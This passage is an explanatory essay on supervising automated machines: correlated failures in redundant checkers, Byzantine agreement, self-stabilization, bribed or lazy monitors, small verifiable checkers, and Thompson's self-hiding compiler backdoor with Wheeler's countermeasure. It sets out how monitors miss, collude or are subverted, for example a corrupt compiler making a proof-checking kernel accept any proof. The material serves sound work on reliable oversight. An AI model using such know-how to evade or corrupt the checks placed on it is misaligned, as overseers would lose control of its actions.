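Voting can even make things worse. If 60 per cent of possible programs fail on some input, a single program fails 60 per cent of the time, but a majority of three fails about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 68 per cent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system became more reliable up to seven programs and less reliable beyond that, because the majority was increasingly likely to be wrong on the hardest inputs. This problem doesn't arise if any one supervisor can stop an action, since adding another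 can only reduce the misses, though it also produces more false alarms.

### Making the designs differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the programmers all come from the same population and so tend to find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs developed by deliberately different methods, where an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

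Suppose half of all harmful actions are thefts and half are accidental deletions. One supervisor misses 20 per cent of the thefts and none of the deletions, while another misses 20 per cent of the deletions and none of the thefts. Each misses 10 per cent overall, but no action gets past both. If their misses were independent, 1 per cent of harmful actions would get past both. Littlewood and Miller showed that separate programs could, in theory, also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

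It is hard to find methods that are unlikely to share faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would probably do little to reduce shared faults. Two teams using different programming languages can still misunderstand geometry in the same way. A supervisor that uses different evidence is more likely to help, as ground radar helped Petrov. Radar can also be wrong, but sunlight on a cloud won't make it report a missile.

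Measuring how well a diverse system works is also hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the research and found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement about how much. They mention that catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls should happen less than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can run two programs long enough to count how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at such levels of reliability.

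Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of the same program. According to Shape of Code, language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with writing many versions from one specification. But versions written by the same model may share its mistakes.

### Supervisors of supervisors

The supervisors discussed so far all check the same actions. An owner can instead add one that checks only the supervisor below it, like the circuit that tests a smoke alarm's battery.

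The alarm described earlier is dead for 5 per cent of the time. An automatic tester that checks it every day would remove nearly all of that dead time, provided the tester works. If the tester is also dead 5 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, the alarm will be dead without anyone knowing for roughly 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent, of the time. A second tester that checks the first would reduce this to roughly 0.01 per cent. The regress of supervision does little harm here, because each layer deals with a much smaller problem than the one below it, and the owner can stop after two or three layers.

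Adding layers of testers can only make the bottom supervisor work as well as its design allows. If an alarm misses 10 per cent of faults even when it is working perfectly, the system will still miss at least 10 per cent with a hundred testers above it.

A different problem arises if each supervisor tells the next one what to look for. The economist Oliver Williamson described it in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In his model of a firm, each manager's subordinates carry out only part of what the manager intends, because instructions lose detail on the way down and people pursue their own aims. The losses accumulate from rank to rank. Williamson cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which a drawing of an owl became a cat after 18 copies, each made by a person working from the previous person's copy.

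Suppose each rank carries out 90 per cent of what the rank above intends, and there are five ranks below the owner. The share of the owner's intentions that reaches the bottom is

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59 per cent.*

If every manager has five subordinates, the bottom rank contains 3,125 workers, but they do only as much of what the owner wants as about 1,845 perfectly directed workers would, or 59 per cent. Another rank would raise the number of workers to 15,625 but reduce the share to 53 per cent. The firm would get more done in total, but less per worker, and would have to pay more managers. Williamson used this cumulative loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

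Three supervisors that are each 90 per cent reliable catch 99.9 per cent of harmful actions if they independently check the same action and any of them can stop it. If they instead pass the owner's instructions down a chain, only 73 per cent of what the owner wanted reaches the bottom.

The losses don't have to accumulate. An owner can give every supervisor the same written rules instead of depending on each one to pass them on, and can occasionally inspect the work at the bottom to find out what the ranks in between have lost. Bartlett's owl would have changed much less if everyone had copied the original. Williamson's figure also leaves out the possibility that a subordinate corrects a superior's mistake.

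### Complexity and neglect

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system more dangerous, because they add parts that can fail or affect other parts in unexpected ways. In 1966 a nuclear reactor near Detroit partially melted down after a metal plate that designers had added as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Knight and Leveson also noted that redundancy can reduce reliability simply by adding components.

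Sagan also argued that people may take less care when they know others are checking too. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 90 per cent of faults. Two equally careful inspectors, working independently, would together miss only 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 70 per cent, together they miss 9 per cent, barely less than the 10 per cent that one careful inspector misses. If each catches only 65 per cent, they miss about 12 per cent, which is worse than one careful inspector working alone.

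FirstEnergy had a similar gap. The computer staff knew that both servers had failed and should have realised that this would stop the alarms, but investigators found no sign that they told the operators. While the computer staff looked after the servers and the operators looked after the power lines, nobody checked for most of that afternoon whether alarms were reaching the control room.

Managers may also offset the extra safety by taking more risk. After adding a second program to check payments, the bank might raise its daily limit from £10,000 to £100,000. Frauds might then become rarer but cost more each time, leaving the bank no safer.

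Sagan was writing about guards at nuclear sites, where a further danger is that a guard might be a thief. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief, a site with 100 guards has nearly a 10 per cent chance of employing at least one. Automatic supervisors can create a similar risk, because each one that can stop or change a machine gives an intruder another way to interfere with it.

Some backups may still help. Installing a second program doesn't make the first one check less carefully, so neglect is mainly a problem among the people who design, test and maintain the software. A team that knows another checker will follow theirs may test their own less thoroughly, and their supervisor's miss rate could rise from 10 per cent to 20 per cent before anyone measures it.

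### When another layer is worth adding

A new supervisor's value depends on how many of the harmful actions that the others all miss it would catch. Its record on ordinary cases can be very misleading. In the table, every supervisor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions when tested alone. But if a tenth of the misses share a cause, the second supervisor misses 18 per cent of what gets past the first, the third misses 59 per cent of what gets past the first two, and the fourth misses 94 per cent of what gets past the first three.

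The product of these rates is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses. If each new layer catches at least some fixed share of what remains, the misses shrink towards zero. Ten layers that each catch half let through fewer than one harmful action in 1,000. If each layer catches a rapidly shrinking share, the misses can level off well above zero, as they do at 1 per cent in the table. The example with easy and hard cases falls between the two. Later supervisors are much less useful than the second, but each still catches about 45 per cent of what remains, so the misses keep falling.

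An owner can estimate this share by testing the new supervisor on cases that the existing supervisors missed. But the test can only include misses that somebody eventually discovered, and the most dangerous misses may be those that nobody has noticed.

When several supervisors depend on the same part, that part becomes the weak point. Suppose three supervisors together miss 0.1 per cent of dangerous pressures in a boiler, but they all use the same valve to release the steam, and it sticks one time in 100. The system then fails to relieve about 1.1 per cent of dangerous pressures, and a fourth supervisor would reduce this only to about 1 per cent. A better valve, or a second valve of a different design, would help far more.

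In software, the shared part might be a specification, a database or the program that switches to the backup. At FirstEnergy, the automatic transfer worked as designed and carried the fault to the second server. Time can be a shared weakness too, because supervisors that work one after another each use up part of the same intervention window.

Engineers who find such a part can try to make it simple enough to verify completely, or have several machines check one another so that no single part makes the final decision.

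## Can machines check one another without a final supervisor?

Nobody can build an endless series of supervisors, but three machines can supervise one another in a circle, with A checking B, B checking C, and C checking A. Every machine then has a supervisor, and none is the final one. But a faulty machine would also be checking one of the others.

### Voting with unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines in which every component sometimes fails, including those that correct the others. He assumed that each component has a small fixed probability of giving the wrong output every time it operates, independently of everything else.

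Errors then build up. In one of his examples, a simple memory component stores a signal by repeatedly passing it back to itself. If it makes a mistake once in 200 cycles, its chance of holding the right value is 68 per cent after 100 cycles and about 50 per cent after 1,000, which makes the memory useless. In later work on the same problem, Gács (1986) wrote that stored information decays and "must be actively maintained".

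Von Neumann's remedy was to give three copies of a machine the same inputs and send their answers to a voting component, which outputs the majority answer. The other two copies then outvote a single wrong one, but the voting component can also fail. If each copy is independently wrong with probability *η* and the voting component with probability *ε*, the result is wrong with probability

*η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).*

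Suppose the voting component fails 1 per cent of the time. One vote reduces the error from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent. An engineer can then make three copies of the arrangement, including its voting component, and add another component to take a vote on their answers. This reduces the error to 1.4 per cent, and more rounds bring it down to about 1.03 per cent, where it stays. The error can't fall below 1 per cent because the last voting component can fail even when all its inputs are correct.

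In this scheme, "stable" means the error rate stays constant however many steps the machine carries out. The machine still makes mistakes, but they no longer accumulate.

Even this requires components that fail less than one time in six. If they fail 8 per cent of the time, the error settles at about 10 per cent. If they fail 20 per cent of the time, voting raises an initial error of 10 per cent to 22 per cent after one vote and 27 per cent after two. The error eventually approaches 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin.

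That limit applies only when every component votes on three copies of the same signal. Most components in a real machine combine different signals, so the errors in their inputs add up. When von Neumann allowed for this, his construction needed components that failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of components for every extra step in the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components, a figure he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

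He then found a way to remove the floor by no longer relying on a single final component. Each signal travels along a bundle of thousands of wires. The signal means yes if at least 93 per cent of them carry a pulse, and no if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, the wires pass through a stage that shuffles them and takes many small majority votes, which pushes a bundle that is 90 per cent active back towards 100 per cent. The shuffling keeps wires that share a recent error out of the same vote.

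If components fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in 2.7 per cent of operations, while a bundle of 10,000 wires malfunctions in about one in six billion. If components fail more than about 1.07 per cent of the time, no number of wires is enough. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of his day, though not necessarily for a nervous system. But according to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was unhappy that his results required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

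The floor returns if one device has to read the bundle and act on it, as in a valve with a single motor. A muscle avoids this problem because thousands of fibres pull together, so a few that misfire make little difference.

Von Neumann also admitted that his assumption of independent failures was unrealistic. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann used to ask how he could still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whisky. The whisky is a common cause of failure because it affects his neurons together, so having more neurons affected in the same way wouldn't obviously help.

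### Finding the faulty machine

Voting can overrule a faulty machine without identifying it. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966; journal version 1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien worked out when machines that test one another can identify the faulty ones. They assumed that a working machine always gives the correct verdict on a machine it tests, but that a faulty one may give either verdict, whatever the tested machine's condition.

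Suppose A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and at most one of them is faulty. These are the possible results:

| Faulty machine | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Pass or fail | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |

No set of results fits more than one row, so the results always identify the faulty machine. For example, suppose B passes C and C fails A. If B is working, then C is working too. If B is faulty, C must be working because only one machine can be faulty. C is working either way, so its verdict is correct and A is faulty.

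The method does not work if two machines are faulty. Suppose A and B are faulty. A passes B, B fails C, and C correctly fails A. The results are pass, fail, fail, which match the row for a fault in C, so an engineer who relied on the table would replace C, the only working machine.

Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to *t* faulty machines takes at least 2*t* + 1 machines in total, so the working machines have to outnumber the faulty ones. If half the machines were faulty, every machine could pass the members of its own half and fail those of the other. The results would be the same whichever half was faulty, so nobody could tell from them which half to replace.

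Each machine must also have at least *t* testers, because otherwise they could all be faulty. Five machines in a circle are enough to identify two faulty ones if each tests the next two, for a total of ten tests. If each tests only the next one, two faults can produce the same results as one. Those five tests can still identify at least one faulty machine, so an engineer could replace it and test again, but this takes longer. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) shows that having enough machines and testers is sufficient if no two machines test each other.

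Preparata and colleagues point out that if each machine in a circle tests the next one and passes it, either all the machines are working or all are faulty. Priest's endless row of objects, where each is active only if the next one makes it so, has the same problem. A limit on the number of faults rules out all the machines being faulty, but the tests can't establish that limit. The owner needs another source for it, such as records of how often similar machines have broken down.

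Something also has to collect the verdicts and compare them with the table. If one computer does this, it becomes the final supervisor. Each machine could instead collect all the verdicts, but then a faulty machine might report one verdict to A and the opposite to B.

### Conflicting messages

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studies this kind of fault in a group of computers that each hold a value, such as a sensor reading, and exchange messages about it. All the working computers must end up with the same list of values, and the list must contain the correct value for every working computer. The paper shows that a group needs four computers to tolerate one fault. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough.

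Suppose three computers on an aircraft, A, B and C, exchange readings of its speed. C is faulty and sends A a reading of 200 knots but sends B a reading of 300. A and B then send each other the readings they received from C. A now has a message from C that gives 200 and a message from B that C's reading was 300.

A would have received the same messages if C had been working and had sent 200 to both, and B had been faulty and changed the figure. A would then have to record 200 for C, and since the messages are identical, it has to record 200 in both cases. By the same reasoning, B has to record 300, so the two working computers disagree. More rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty computer can keep sending messages that fit both explanations.

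A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. Suppose C sends A and B a reading of 200 but sends D a reading of 300. After A, B and D exchange the figures they received, each has two reports of 200 and one of 300, so they all record 200. If C sends three different figures, no two reports agree, and all three computers record that C has no valid reading. If D is faulty instead of C, A and B still each have two correct reports of C's reading, which outvote anything D sends.

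Tolerating *m* faulty computers generally takes at least 3*m* + 1 computers in total. The procedure Pease and colleagues describe also takes *m* + 1 rounds of messages, so tolerating two faults requires seven computers and three rounds. If the intervention window allows only three rounds, adding computers won't let this procedure tolerate a third fault.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease later described the problem as one of generals surrounding a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. With only spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Engineers now use the term "Byzantine faults" for faults that produce conflicting messages.

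Mutual testing needs only three machines for one fault because its results are the same for everyone who reads them. Signed messages can also reduce the number of machines needed. Pease and colleagues proposed that each computer sign its messages with a code that the others can check but can't forge. If C sends a signed 200 to A and a signed 300 to B, A and B can prove that C is faulty by comparing the two messages. A faulty computer can still send false readings or fail to pass messages on, but it can't alter another computer's messages. The working computers can then agree no matter how many of the others are faulty.

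The computers may still agree on a false reading. If C's sensor is broken and C sends 300 to everyone, all the computers correctly record that C reported 300. They also need a rule for choosing a speed from the list. The middle value works well if most of the readings are close to the truth, but it will be wrong if ice has blocked most of the sensors. In this method, stability means that the working computers always finish with identical lists, whatever the faulty ones do.

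Pease and colleagues also assumed that the network never fails, delivers messages with negligible delay, and always lets each computer identify the sender. The method therefore depends on trusting the network, even though no computer has final authority over the others.

### Circuits that expose their own faults

A simple checking circuit might send its result over one wire, with 0 for "no fault" and 1 for "fault". If that wire sticks at 0, the checker fails silently, much like FirstEnergy's alarm. Since the late 1960s, engineers have designed self-checking circuits with two wires that carry opposite values as long as everything is working.

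Suppose two computers monitor the pressure in a boiler. If the pressure is too high, the first sends a 1 and the second sends a 0. If it is safe, the first sends a 0 and the second a 1. Equal values mean that the computers disagree or a wire is faulty. For longer answers, engineers use a circuit that combines many such pairs into one, designed so that its own faults also produce equal values.

Engineers call a circuit *totally self-checking* if it meets two conditions for every fault on a predefined list. First, some input that occurs in normal use must make the fault produce an invalid output, such as two equal values where the values should differ. Second, until that happens, the fault must not produce a wrong output that looks valid.

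In normal use, the boiler's pressure may stay safe for months, and the first wire carries a 0 all that time. If that wire sticks at 0, nobody can tell until the pressure rises too high. The second wire then changes to 0 as well, and the two equal values reveal the fault. But if the second wire has meanwhile stuck at 1, the pair will still indicate a safe pressure, and the boiler could burst without warning. Frequent tests with a simulated high pressure would usually expose the first fault before the second occurs.

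Such a circuit is stable only in the sense that one listed fault can't make it give a wrong answer that looks right. It doesn't repair itself, and it loses this protection if a second fault arrives before anything has exposed the first. Something also has to respond when the two wires carry equal values, such as a relay that keeps the burner on only while the values differ, and the wires don't check that relay.

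### Recovering from any starting point

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1974) showed in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* that a group of machines can recover from an error that none of them detects. Suppose several computers arranged in a ring share a printer and have to take turns. Each can read only its own number and those of its neighbours, so none can check whether the system as a whole is in order.

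In the simplest of Dijkstra's three solutions, the computers follow these rules:

- Computer 0 may move if its number equals that of the last computer in the ring. Its move adds one to its number, or returns it to zero after the highest number.
- Every other computer may move if its number differs from that of the computer before it. Its move copies that number.

A computer may use the printer only when it is allowed to move. Suppose three computers each hold a number, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If all three start at 0, only computer 0 may move, which gives 1, 0, 0. Only computer 1 may move next, giving 1, 1, 0. Computer 2 then moves, giving 1, 1, 1, and it is computer 0's turn again.

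Suppose a power surge changes the numbers to 2, 1, 2. All three computers may now use the printer, so their pages could get mixed up. If computer 0 moves first, the numbers become 0, 1, 2, and only computers 1 and 2 may move. If computer 1 then copies the 0, the numbers become 0, 0, 2, and only computer 2 may move. The computers are taking turns again after two moves, although none of them detected the error.

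Dijkstra calls a system *self-stabilizing* if it always reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever permitted move happens at each step. In the printer example, a legitimate state is one in which exactly one computer may move. Every permitted move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.

This is a stronger kind of recovery than voting because it works even if the surge has corrupted every number, but it works only if the computers still follow the rules. If computer 1 breaks down and never copies its neighbour's number, the turn soon reaches it and stays there. Even a finite number of moves may take longer than the intervention window allows. Two computers can also use the printer at once while the system recovers, which is tolerable for a printer but might not be for two trains that share a track.

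The ring has no supervisor, but Dijkstra wrote that his crucial discovery was that the computers couldn't all be identical. If every computer followed the copying rule, none of them could move once all the numbers were the same. Computer 0 keeps the turn moving by following a different rule, though that computer sees no more of the ring than the others do.

### Guards who can take bribes

The faulty machines discussed so far have nothing to gain from their faults, but human guards might, and so might a company that sells checking software and would rather not report its own mistakes. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) asked whether rules can work when the people who enforce them might break them.

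In a Nash equilibrium, no one can gain by changing only their own behaviour, so some economists call it self-enforcing. Hurwicz objected that these economists usually consider only the moves the rules allow. A guard might have nothing to gain from any other legal move but a lot to gain from stealing. Hurwicz called the game that includes illegal moves the "true game", and said that enforcement succeeds when legal behaviour is more attractive than illegal behaviour in that game.

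Hurwicz described a circle in which guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He said the circle works if watching a guard makes that guard truthful. That is a large assumption, because it includes most of what the circle is supposed to achieve.

He also observed that a normally law-abiding person may have no reason to obey the rules when everyone else is breaking them. A guard may get a reward for reporting a theft to an honest colleague, but may only make an enemy by reporting it to a thief. Honesty and corruption can therefore both be stable, in the sense that no guard gains by changing alone, so a circle of guards that starts out corrupt may have no way to correct itself.

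Hurwicz gave an example of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Higher judicial officials eventually organised a sting operation, which led to prosecutions. They had selfish reasons to do it, because it advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can play a similar part by removing corrupt officials from office, even though those officials have authority over them. Hurwicz thought some people would enforce rules for ethical reasons, and called them *intervenors*.

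Some rules don't need guards. He mentioned spikes in car parks that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. The spikes enforce a rule set in advance and, unlike a guard, can't be bribed.

Bribery is a serious problem for any row of guards who watch each other. Suppose guard 2 catches guard 1 stealing. If guard 2 reports the theft, he earns £1,000 and guard 1 loses a job worth £50,000 to him. If guard 1 instead pays guard 2 £5,000 to stay silent, both are better off. Guard 3 is supposed to report guard 2 for taking the bribe, but guard 2 can bribe guard 3 in the same way.

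*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, by the economist Bruno Strulovici (2021), analyses this problem for guards who have no ethical motives. It finds that monitoring is impossible if any two neighbouring guards can make such deals, unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. The paper studies a chain, but closing the chain into a circle could make matters worse, because guard 1 would then have some power over guard 3, who is supposed to watch the guard that guard 1 bribed.

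Guards may also stop looking. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor a monitor, and answered that a monitor who keeps the firm's profits has enough reason to do the job. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, David Rahman (2012) proposed a contract that tests a hired monitor with deliberately arranged lapses. This gives the monitor a reason to do the job even if monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor observes.

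Suppose workers at a factory never leave faults in their products because an inspector checks them. The inspector can save effort by reporting that everything is fine without looking, and she will always be right. Once the workers realise this, they have no reason to be careful. To prevent this, the owner secretly asks workers to leave a fault in one product in 20, and pays the inspector £40 for each of these faults she finds. If checking a product takes effort she values at £1, she has a reason to look, because she earns an average of £2 per check. If the owner also fines her £5 for each false report, she would lose an average of £2.75 per product by calling every product faulty.

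Planting fewer faults wastes fewer products but requires larger rewards. If the owner plants one fault in 1,000 products, the reward must exceed £1,000 to make checking worthwhile. The faults also have to stay secret. A worker who has planted one could tell the inspector where it is for a share of the reward, and the inspector could then ignore the other products.

Because the owner knows where she planted the faults, she can test the inspector without needing a second inspector to assess the first, or a third to assess the second. But she also needs a reason to run the tests herself. An owner who loses money when customers return faulty products has that reason, while a manager whose bonus depends on favorable inspection reports may prefer not to find out what the inspector misses.

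### What a circle takes for granted

Each of these methods assumes a limit on how much can go wrong. Mutual testing and agreement by messages assume a limit on the number of faulty machines, while von Neumann's method assumes a limit on how often each component fails. A self-checking circuit must expose one fault before another occurs. Dijkstra's method allows the numbers in every computer to be corrupted, as long as the rules are intact. Hurwicz's and Rahman's methods require someone who gains from enforcing the rules or enforces them out of principle.

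A method may give no warning when there are more faults than it can tolerate. Two faulty machines in a circle of three can make the working one look faulty, and poor voting components make a good answer no better than chance. An owner can make exceeding the limit less likely by adding machines. Suppose each machine has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty on any day, independently of the others. Four machines that can tolerate one Byzantine fault will exceed their limit about once in four and a half years, while seven that can tolerate two will exceed theirs about once in 80 years.

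The 80-year figure assumes that the machines fail independently. If a bad software update disables all seven once in 1,000 days, the system will fail about every two years and eight months. The owner also shouldn't run the same program on more than two of the machines, because a mistake in it would then make more than two fail at once, which is over the limit. Seven machines therefore need at least four different programs, and even these may share mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

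A coalition is more dangerous than a common cause because its members can choose when to fail. Mutual testing and the agreement procedures allow for this, since their models let faulty machines do the most damaging thing possible, including working together. These methods fail only if the coalition exceeds the limit. Von Neumann's voting has no such protection, because a correctly working voting component passes on any wrong answer that two of the three copies share. For Strulovici's guards, a deal between any two neighbours is enough to defeat the scheme.

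All these methods also need an agreed standard of correct behaviour. Preparata and colleagues assume that a working machine never misjudges another. Suppose all three machines in the circle are working, but A wrongly fails B. The results are fail, pass, pass, and the table identifies B as faulty. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of failing a working machine, an engineer will replace a working machine after about 3 per cent of rounds. Repeating the tests helps if the errors are random, but not if A always misjudges B.

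For some tasks, nobody has an exact test. Suppose three programs assess a loan application, and two approve it while the third refuses. The third may be faulty, more cautious, or the only one that noticed a problem. Dijkstra could define a legitimate state as one in which a single computer had its turn, but a bank can't define a good loan so precisely. Machines that control one another, a possibility Lem also considered, can agree about the loan without anyone having told them what the bank wants. If all three learned from the bank's past decisions, they may agree because they copied the same prejudice from its staff.

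## Can the chain end in a checker that people can verify?

A bank can't define a good loan precisely, but it can define a payment of more than £10,000. When people can state a standard this precisely, they may not need a circle of machines. They can end the chain with one small checker and examine it before anything runs.

Such a checker is part of the trusted base, so people's confidence in it has to come from examining it. They can spend months on this, even if the checker will later make each decision in a microsecond. But the checker has to be small. At 50 lines an hour, a careful reader needs ten hours for a 500-line program. A 100,000-line program would take her 2,000 hours, or a working year, and by the end she would have forgotten much of the beginning.

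### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try dividing it by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed on the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding and the work of checking grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover two such primes from their product.

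Proofs often have the same property. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. One common rule lets you add "B" if the list already contains "A" and "if A then B". If there are ten possible steps at each line, there are 10²⁰ possible lists of 20 lines. A program searching for a proof may have to try a great many of them, but the checker only has to read the 20 lines of the finished proof.

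Mathematicians use programs called proof assistants, in which a small part called the *kernel* does this checking. Some kernels have only a few hundred lines of code. The rest of the program, which helps to find proofs, can be very large and full of mistakes, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step.

A supervisor can work in the same way. Before a machine installs new software on a server, for example, the kernel could require a proof that the software never changes another program's files. A very fast machine can use its speed to search for the proof. The people in charge don't have to read the proof, as long as they have examined the kernel.

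However, the kernel also stops safe software that nobody has proved safe. Some proofs are so long that checking them would take more time than the intervention window allows.

### A monitor that may be perfect

People who examine a small checker may still miss a mistake in it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much such a checker is worth when people are only fairly sure it has no faults.

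One example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor without the other. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The second does much less and doesn't depend on software.

Littlewood and Rushby call the simple system "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. It is "possibly perfect" if people have grounds for believing this but can't be certain. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the main system fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that the simple system is imperfect. The reactor fails to shut down only if the main system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

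*chance that both systems fail ≤ p*<sub>A</sub> *× p*<sub>B</sub>.

If the main system fails one time in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the limit is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 emergencies.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs underestimates how often both fail, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Multiplication works here because *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the simple system has a fault, not the rate at which it fails, and a difficult emergency can't change whether the fault exists. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that a faulty simple system fails every time the main system does, so difficult emergencies can't make both failing together more likely than they calculated.

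The answer averages two very different possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the simple system is perfect, in which case the two systems never fail together, and a 1 per cent chance that it is imperfect and perhaps useless, in which case the reactor could fail to shut down one time in 1,000. Installing the same design in 50 power stations doesn't spread this risk, because a design fault would be in all 50.

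The same reasoning applies to a simple monitor that watches a machine in continuous use. If the machine does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the monitor will on average miss at most one dangerous action in 100,000 hours.

### What the multiplication assumes

In practice, experts have to estimate both probabilities, and evidence about one may affect their estimate of the other. If the main system fails in a test, for example, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the reactor and made the same mistake in the simple system.

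The experts might, for example, think the engineers are equally likely to be careful or careless. With careful engineers, the main system would fail one time in 10,000 and the simple one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. With careless engineers, both figures would be 19 times as high. The averages would still be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the limit on joint failures would be about 1.8 in 100,000, nearly double the earlier result. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues confirm in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that this dependence between the experts' beliefs remains even where multiplication is valid.

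Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance for anything that could defeat both systems, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which brings the total to about 1 in 50,000. If better engineering reduced both *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> to 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly more than 1 in 100,000.

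The probability that the simple system is imperfect is the hardest figure to justify. Tests can show that a main system fails no more than about one time in 10,000, but no number of successful tests can prove that a simple system will never fail. Experts have to rely on its simplicity, on proofs about its design and on the absence of failures so far. A single failure in the final tests would disprove the claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience estimating such probabilities, and they chose 1 in 100 as a cautious figure.

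### A compiler that hides its own corruption

People who examine a program usually read its source code, the text that programmers write. Before a computer can run it, a program called a compiler normally has to translate it into machine code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a corrupt compiler could make this examination useless. Ken Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and his example was the Unix login program:

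1. A programmer changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that lets the programmer log in as any user.
2. The programmer adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The programmer compiles this source code, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both changes from the source code.

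The source code of the compiler and the login program now looks clean. But the corrupt compiler copies the changes into each new compiler and makes each new login program accept the secret password. Recompiling everything from clean source code therefore doesn't help.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code would protect people from untrusted code. His example was a compiler, but someone could hide a similar change in the program that loads other programs, or in the instructions built into a processor, where it would be even harder to find.

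A corrupt compiler could also recognise a proof-checking kernel and make it accept any proof containing a certain line. This could happen even if people had read all 500 lines of the kernel's source code and judged every line correctly.

### Comparing two compilers

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect this attack with a second compiler, an idea that Henry Spencer had briefly described in 1998. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's supplier says that the compiler produced itself from its own published source code. The test has three steps:

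1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting machine code will normally differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do what the source code specifies.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two should be identical if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, because both come from translating the same source code by the same method. If the suspect contains Thompson's changes, the two will differ, because the second compiler was not designed to insert them.

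Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was a deliberately corrupted compiler for the programming language Lisp. It translated a small mathematical program exactly as an uncorrupted compiler did, but it altered a login program. Wheeler's method exactly reproduced the uncorrupted compiler and detected the corruption in the other. He also applied it to a version of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, and exactly reproduced its main C compiler, a file of about 6.2 million bytes.

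The second compiler doesn't have to be fast or free of faults. It can even be corrupt, as long as the corruption doesn't affect the test. An accidental fault that did affect the test would probably make the results differ, so it would be noticed. The two compilers therefore don't have to be as independent as N-version programming assumed its versions were. An attacker who wanted to defeat the method by corrupting compilers would have to corrupt both in ways that produced matching results.

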